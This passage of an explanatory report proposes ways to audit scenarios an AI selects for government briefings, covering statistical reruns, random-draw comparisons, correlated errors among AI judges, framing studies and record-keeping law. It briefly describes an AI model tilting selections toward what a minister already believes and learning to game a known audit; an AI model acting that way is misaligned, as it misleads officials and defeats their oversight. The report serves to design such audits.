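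A single model can also serve many offices. If ten ministries rely on ten separate advisers whose errors are unrelated and typically about 10 points, the average error across the ten decisions is typically about 3 points, because the errors partly cancel out. If all ten ministries use one model with a 10-point slant, the errors don't cancel out and the average is 10 points. The assistant that one government tried in eight ministries could have this effect if officials used it to choose scenarios. Among the foresight experts surveyed, 51% used off-the-shelf tools, most often Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT.

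Committees aren't independent of one another either, as the overlap in people and models behind the climate scenarios shows. AI could strengthen this dependence and extend it to subjects where ministries now use different advisers. One advantage of a shared slant is that it can be fixed for everyone in one place.

### Could AI widen the range?

Many of the gaps in the climate panel's pool, such as the shortage of low-growth futures and of pathways for Africa, had to do with money and expertise. Language models make it much cheaper to draft a neglected scenario. *Augmented foresight*, a European Parliament research briefing, predicts that generative AI will help analysts spot early signs of change and develop richer scenarios. Some experts in the foresight survey already use AI to invent extreme scenarios and look for blind spots in their own thinking.

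One of the emergency planners had a similar experience. When the simulated crowd ignored an announcement and kept heading for an exit near a fire, he was frustrated at first, then recognised that his own expectations had biased his planning. A committee could get some of the same benefit by asking a model for fifty scenarios in which the committee's preferred policy fails, and keeping the few that no member had thought of.

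But a language model may not supply unusual futures unless someone asks for them. The World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025) reports that many users found AI's output shallow or derivative. Some also worried that English-language and Western sources dominate the data, which could hide early signs of change in other regions. If so, AI would be least helpful for Africa and other places that already have few scenarios. And before a written story about a low-growth world can be used as an emissions pathway, someone has to check with a quantitative model that its energy use, economy and land use fit together.

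Officials also need to know enough to notice what is missing. An opinion article in Computer Weekly argues that policymakers have usually first built expertise by gathering and summarising evidence, which language models do well. A junior official who never has to read through a pool of scenarios may save weeks of work but later find it harder to think of futures the model left out.

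## How an AI's choice of scenarios could be audited

If officials no longer read through the pool of scenarios, someone else has to be able to check what an AI picked from it. An AI is easier to check than a committee in one way, because its selection can be repeated. The people who chose the IPCC's seven pathways can't forget them and choose again, but an auditor can run a language model on the same pool a hundred times if the pool was saved.

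The audit below is a proposal. Researchers and regulators already use parts of it for other purposes, but none of the sources discussed here describes a government using it on scenarios an AI chose.

### What the auditor needs

| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| Every scenario generated or collected, including deleted drafts | The auditor has to compare the shown set with something |
| All prompts and settings, and the exact version of the model | A model can change while its name stays the same |
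| The selection rule, dated before the selection | Someone can write a rule afterwards to fit any set |
| The shown set, with its order and wording | Order and wording can steer readers too |
| The discarded scenarios, with any reasons given | The most important scenario may be among them |
| Every run of the selection, including unused ones | Someone may have repeated the selection until they liked the result |

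Unused runs matter because someone can repeat an unbiased procedure and present only the most favorable result. Suppose an aide uses the pool of 1,000 scenarios with net benefits spread evenly from 0 to 100. The aide has the software pick one scenario at random from each quarter of the range, looks at the result, and does this 20 times. Even if the software works correctly in every run, there is a better than 80% chance that at least one of the 20 sets averages above 55, which is enough to persuade the official who would reject the policy if she saw the whole pool.

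Even careful researchers find it hard to keep a complete record. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) logged the exact version of each OpenAI model it tested. It reached three other models through an intermediary, and its logs don't show which provider's servers ran them.

Some software already records what it withholds. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) describes SpotMe, a research assistant that follows a user's screen and speech and decides when to interrupt. An audit panel lists some of the contributions SpotMe considered and withheld, with the reasons for and against speaking. But these entries are explanations written for the user, and they don't trace the model's reasoning. If an AI reports that it dropped a drought scenario for being "less relevant", the auditor still has to test whether that was the real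 reason.

### Rerunning the selection

In the simplest test, the auditor gives the same model the same pool of scenarios and the same prompt. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so the auditor repeats the selection many times and checks how unusual the official's set is among the results. If the reruns almost never produce a similar set, someone may have edited the official's set by hand or used a different prompt from the one on file.

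The auditor can then change something that shouldn't affect the selection, such as the order of the scenarios in the pool or the name of the minister who asked. If the model picks more pessimistic scenarios for a reader who dislikes the policy, it is tailoring its selection to the reader.

Rerunning the model doesn't detect a slanted rule for choosing scenarios, because the rule gives the same slanted set every time. It also can't catch an aide who ran the model 20 times and kept the set they liked best, since that set could have come from a single run. Auditors can't use the test at all once the company withdraws the model.

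### Comparing the set with random draws

A computer can also make thousands of random sets under the rule that the selector claims to have followed, and check whether the shown set looks like one of them. In the example of four scenarios from 1,000, the selector promised one from each quarter of the range. If it picks at random within each quarter, each result is equally likely to fall anywhere in a band 25 points wide. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results stray from their average, is then:

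One pick: 25 / √12 ≈ 7.2

The average of four picks: 7.2 / √4 ≈ 3.6

The selector that always picked near the top of each quarter showed a set that averaged 62.5, about 3.5 standard deviations (12.5 / 3.6) above the pool's average of 50. Only about two random sets in a million would average 62 or more, so a single briefing is enough to detect this selector.

The auditor has to use the right kind of random draw. If four scenarios are drawn from the whole pool without dividing it into quarters, their average has a standard deviation of 14.4. About one in five of these sets averages 62.5 or more, so the same slanted set would not stand out among them.

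A smaller slant is much harder to find. Suppose the selector tilts every set by 3 points, which is less than the 4 or so points it would gain by looking at two random candidates in each quarter and always showing the better one. The table shows what happens if the auditor pools several briefings and raises an alarm when their average is at least three standard deviations too high.

| Independent briefings | Standard deviation of their average | Size of a 3-point tilt, in standard deviations | Chance of an alarm |
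|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 1% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 9% |
| 13 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 27 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 91% |

An auditor cannot detect the tilt from one briefing. It reaches three standard deviations, the threshold for an alarm, after about 13 briefings. Even then, the alarm has only a 50% chance of going off, because random variation is as likely to lower the measured average as to raise it. A lower threshold would catch the tilt sooner but would also flag more honest selectors. At three standard deviations, an honest selector sets off the alarm about once in 700 checks.

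A tilt of 3 points matters in close decisions. It raises the chance that a random set of scenarios will average above 55, and so mislead the official, from about one in twelve to about three in ten.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the pool is complete and that an honest selector picks at random within each quarter. But a careful expert might always choose the best-documented scenario in each quarter, and those might happen to be the favourable ones. A large deviation therefore shows that the selection wasn't random, which is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive.

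It also assumes that the tilt always goes in the same direction. A model that tends to please its users would choose scenarios that favour the policy for ministers who like it and scenarios that count against it for those who don't, and over many briefings the two tilts would cancel out. To catch this, the auditor should measure how far each set of scenarios tilts toward the view the minister already held.

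The briefings have to be independent as well. If ten briefings on energy all reuse the same oil crisis, they don't supply ten separate pieces of evidence. When results have an average correlation of r, a common approximation for how many independent results n of them are worth is:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.2 between briefings, 13 briefings provide less information than four independent ones. Collecting more would never provide more information than five independent briefings, so the auditor could never expect the 3-point tilt to reach three standard deviations.

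Most importantly, the auditor has to measure the outcome the reader cares about. Suppose the selector shows scenarios with net benefits of 24, 34, 58 and 84. These include one from each quarter of the pool and match the pool's average of 50, so a test of the average would not detect the selection. But the cautious official, who requires a benefit of at least 10 in every scenario, will see a worst case of 24 and approve a policy she would reject if she saw the whole pool.

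It is better to agree on a short list of outcomes to test before anyone sees the chosen scenarios than to test everything, including the worst case, the cost to poor households and the date of the first failure. If an auditor tests 20 unrelated outcomes and flags any result more than two standard deviations from its expected value, an honest selector has about a 60% chance of being flagged at least once. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations lowers that chance to about 5%, but makes real bias harder to detect.

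### Asking a second selector

Random draws help little when the selection rule is as vague as "relevant pathways that fit the storyline", because a computer can't use it to draw at random. The auditor can instead give the same pool and instructions to other selectors, either different models or groups of people. If three other selectors all include a drought that the AI left out, the AI's choice needs an explanation.

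The auditor should compare what the sets of scenarios imply for the decision rather than count how many scenarios they share. If two honest selectors each pick one scenario at random from every quarter of the 1,000, their sets will almost never overlap.

This test misses any blind spot the selectors share, and language models share many. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges decide which of two answers was better, using pairs that already had a trusted verdict. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five freely available models with two styles of prompt each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so by the formula above the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

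Better models still tended to make the same mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

It is less clear whether buying from different companies helps. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from one company, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer. Both studies found more shared errors among accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

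When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker AI judges to a panel of six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. An auditor looking for blind spots might accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for more independence. These experiments used questions with right answers, though, and nobody has measured how much models overlap when they pick scenarios. A panel that includes people with different interests would probably be more independent than any group of models.

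### Generating a second pool

The most serious objection to the tests so far is that none of them checks the pool itself. Suppose a "plausibility check" deletes the 110 worst of the 1,000 scenarios before the selection starts, leaving a pool that averages 55.5. A fair draw from that pool passes every test, yet the set it shows the official will, on average, clear her threshold of 55.

If someone kept the deleted drafts, the auditor can put them back and see what changes. Otherwise, the auditor can generate a second pool using other models and prompts, ideally including some prompts written by people who oppose the policy, and look for scenarios unlike any in the first pool. This test can find gaps that come from using only one model or one way of asking.

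Comparing two pools of scenarios can show that the conclusions depend on who generated the pool, but not which pool is better. The comparison also misses whatever all the models leave out. Climate pathways come from large computer models, so a second pool could take years. A faster substitute is to leave out one model at a time, as Sognnaes and Peters did.

### Giving readers different sets

Only an experiment with readers can measure whether the selection changes decisions. The auditor would randomly divide comparable officials into two groups, give one the AI's selected scenarios and the other a random draw from the same pool, and ask both to decide the same question. The auditor could use an old briefing to avoid experimenting on a live decision.

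An audit needs more readers when the effect is smaller. If the AI's set of scenarios raises approval from 30% to 70%, about 20 readers in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If it raises approval from 50% to 65%, the auditor needs about 170 in each group. There aren't enough ministers in any country for that, so the readers would mostly be civil servants, who may respond differently. Each reader should answer alone, so that one persuasive person can't sway the group.

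A difference between the groups doesn't show which group decided better. The AI may have picked four unusually informative scenarios, while the random draw produced four dull ones. A small experiment that finds no difference is weak evidence that there isn't one. Because this test costs far more than random draws, a department might run it once a year on its most important type of briefing and rely on the cheaper tests for the rest.

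### Disasters, gaming and secrecy

A good set of scenarios may contain a higher proportion of disasters than the pool it was drawn from. A planner who wants to know how a flood barrier fails learns little from a representative sample in which the barrier mostly holds. An auditor who treated every departure from the pool's average as bias would push selectors towards sets of typical scenarios.

An auditor can test the set against its declared purpose. For example, a selector could announce that it will pick two scenarios at random from the worst tenth of the pool and two from the rest. Such sets should average 30, and an official who knows this can allow for it. But the audit becomes weaker, because honestly chosen sets vary much more under this rule, with a standard deviation of 9.2 instead of 3.6. Detecting a 3-point tilt at three standard deviations then takes about 85 briefings instead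 of 13. Dividing the other nine tenths of the pool into bands and drawing from each would reduce the number of briefings needed.

Selectors can also game a test they know about, as in the example of 24, 34, 58 and 84. An AI could learn to do this without anyone intending it if its developers used audit results in training. Tax authorities face a similar problem, so they publish the tax rules but not how they choose whom to inspect. An auditor could likewise publish the selection rule but keep a few of the tested outcomes private for a year before revealing them.

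Some logs will be too sensitive to publish because they contain military plans, company data or a minister's half-formed ideas. An auditor with security clearance could read them and publish only the size of the pool, the number of discards and the test results. The department could also publish a digital fingerprint of the log on the day of the briefing. This short code is calculated from the file and no longer matches if anyone alters the file later. The fingerprint can't show that the log was complete to begin with.

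### Can an AI do the auditing?

An ordinary program can draw random sets of scenarios and compare their averages. A language model could read thousands of written scenarios and identify what each is about faster than people could, but its own judgments depend on the wording of the question.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. They wrote two versions of each decision, one giving the chance of success ("60% chance of success") and the other the equivalent chance of failure ("40% chance of not succeeding"). The recommendation changed between yes, no and uncertain in 32.4% of cases. Almost all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.6% of cases went from yes to no or the reverse. An AI auditor with the same weakness would seldom change a pass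 to a fail, but it might well change "unsure" to "fail" because a report gave the share of bad futures left out instead of the share included.

Chandramouli and Gernand tested models on versions of the disease problem and on similar choices about money, storm damage and wildfire. Before choosing, the models could open up to four information cards about the options. The table shows how much more often each model chose the safe option when the wording described gains instead of losses.

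| Model | Gap with no cards, in points | Gap with up to four cards, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 7 |

The gap was usually smaller when models had more information, which is encouraging for an auditor that can read the whole pool. But most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so the cards may have pushed models towards the safe option without making the models less sensitive to wording.

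There is also good counterevidence. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models on simple gambles. The wording and the order of the options barely affected models trained for mathematical reasoning. Both strongly affected conversational models, and the wording affected these models more than it affected the human participants. All six models in the table answered without a reasoning step, so their large gaps fit this pattern.

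However, reasoning models' resistance to framing in gambles doesn't seem to extend to advice in words. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on the gambles but changed its recommendation in 33% of cases in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) reports a similar result for five models, two of which reasoned at length before answering. Framing affected their choices in several stories about sport, careers and military crises, but the effect vanished when Payne gave two of the models the same choices as pure mathematics.

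Payne's largest effect came from a sports story, in which the models chose the riskiest play 86% of the time when their team was 15 points behind with two minutes left, and 1% of the time when the game was tied. This may not be a framing effect, because a good coach might also take more risk when behind. The military stories are closer to policy. In one, about a border dispute, the models chose to match the rival's move 75% of the time in the loss version and 32% in the gain version.

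The highest figures for loaded wording also call for caution. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rewrote moral, medical and legal dilemmas to stress different values, time horizons or vivid details, and three small models changed their decisions 28.6% of the time on average. Rewording with no change of emphasis changed about 18% of decisions. The rewrites were also designed to push each model toward the option it had first rejected, and some arguably changed the facts, such as one that turned "a post with harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate". Still, a selector that uses loaded terms to describe the scenarios it discarded could probably influence an AI auditor, and the simple fixes the paper tested, such as adding instructions to the prompt, made the models more sensitive to framing.

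When Zhang and colleagues restated every probability in a standard form, the share of recommendations that changed fell from 34% to 7% in a smaller test. An AI auditor should therefore get figures in a fixed format and judge each set of scenarios several times, with the wording and order changed. If its verdict depends on the wording, a person should take over.

With several AI auditors, someone has to decide how many must flag a problem before it counts. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026), models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each checked 40 AI-written treatment strategies for gaps and contradictions. Of the 12 strategies that were flagged, ten were flagged by only one model. Requiring two flags would dismiss those ten, and accepting one might mean acting on false alarms. Auditors can also share errors, and looking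 inside the models doesn't make their errors independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared the answers of 15 models with readings taken from their internal activity. The readings produced fewer cases of two models wrongly agreeing, but the errors in the readings were at least as correlated as the errors in the answers.

Test cases with known answers are easy to create for an AI that audits scenarios. A tester can mix 50 honest sets of scenarios with 50 deliberately tilted ones and count how many of each the AI flags. The mix should be realistic, since *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) shows that what an automated auditor elicits from another model can depend on the background material the auditor receives.

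### Precedents in research and online platforms

The IPCC's scenario database is a precedent for publishing the pool of candidate scenarios and the checks run on them, but not for making the final choice in a way that outsiders can repeat.

Preregistration means that researchers write down their predictions and methods before they see the results. Hossain and colleagues preregistered a prediction that judges built on the same family of models, or given the same style of prompt, would share more errors. Readers can tell that the prediction failed on the main dataset because it was on file. Before running 97% of their trials, Chandramouli and Gernand decided that gaps under 10 points would count as small. A department could likewise file its selection rule, list of outcomes and alarm threshold before the AI reads the pool.

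Audits of recommendation systems, which choose what people see on social media, are the closest in subject to an audit of an AI's choice of scenarios. Researchers open test accounts that differ in one respect and record what the platform shows each one. An auditor could similarly rerun the AI's selection with only the minister's name changed. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 makes the largest platforms pay for independent audits every year, but it doesn't cover the software that a ministry uses to prepare its own briefings.

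### What the law makes governments keep

Current rules on public records would preserve the scenarios an AI presents more reliably than those it discards. In August 2026, the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) sent federal agencies a memo titled *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under this guidance, prompts and outputs are likely to be federal records if an agency saves them in its systems and uses them for official business. AI research results that nobody uses are probably not records, and agencies can throw them away. NARA also lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record once they have used it to create a later one. An agency could argue that a pool of scenarios is only an intermediary step towards the briefing. Each agency decides this for itself, so it could also keep everything.

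Other authorities have different rules on which AI records to keep. King County (2026), the local government for the Seattle area, tells staff that all records created by using generative AI for county business are public records that they must manage and retain. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* asks agencies to decide which outputs, prompts and sources to keep based on risk. Britain's information regulator, the ICO, says that freedom of information law covers AI output and the prompts used to produce it if a public body holds them. A citizen could therefore request the discarded scenarios, but only if they still exist.

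The UK government has also committed to publishing records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions with public effect, and an AI that picks scenarios for ministers could well qualify. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) includes steps for protecting sensitive information, so secrecy needn't prevent all publication. But each record describes a tool and how it is used, so an auditor would still need the pool of scenarios the AI chose from for a particular briefing.

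The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules on logs, but they probably don't apply to policy briefings. The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires "high-risk" AI systems to record events automatically. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk uses listed in the law's third annex, which now start to apply on 2 December 2027. *High-risk AI systems*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the annex's eight areas, which include policing, migration and the justice system but not advice to ministers.

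In the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, an AI that studies the facts of a case and picks the relevant precedents for a judge counts as high-risk because it influences the decision. An AI that picks four future scenarios for a minister has much the same kind of influence and could affect far more people.

Even where the Act applies, its logs may not include what an auditor needs to check how scenarios were chosen. Article 12 sets detailed minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must include the input data for searches that led to a match, but the article doesn't mention searches that found nothing. Users of high-risk systems have to keep logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, but a dispute over a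 flood barrier could easily start years after the briefing. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are insufficient because many failures come from how people and AI divide the work. An audit of scenario choice would therefore also need a record of who asked for another run and who removed a scenario the AI had picked.
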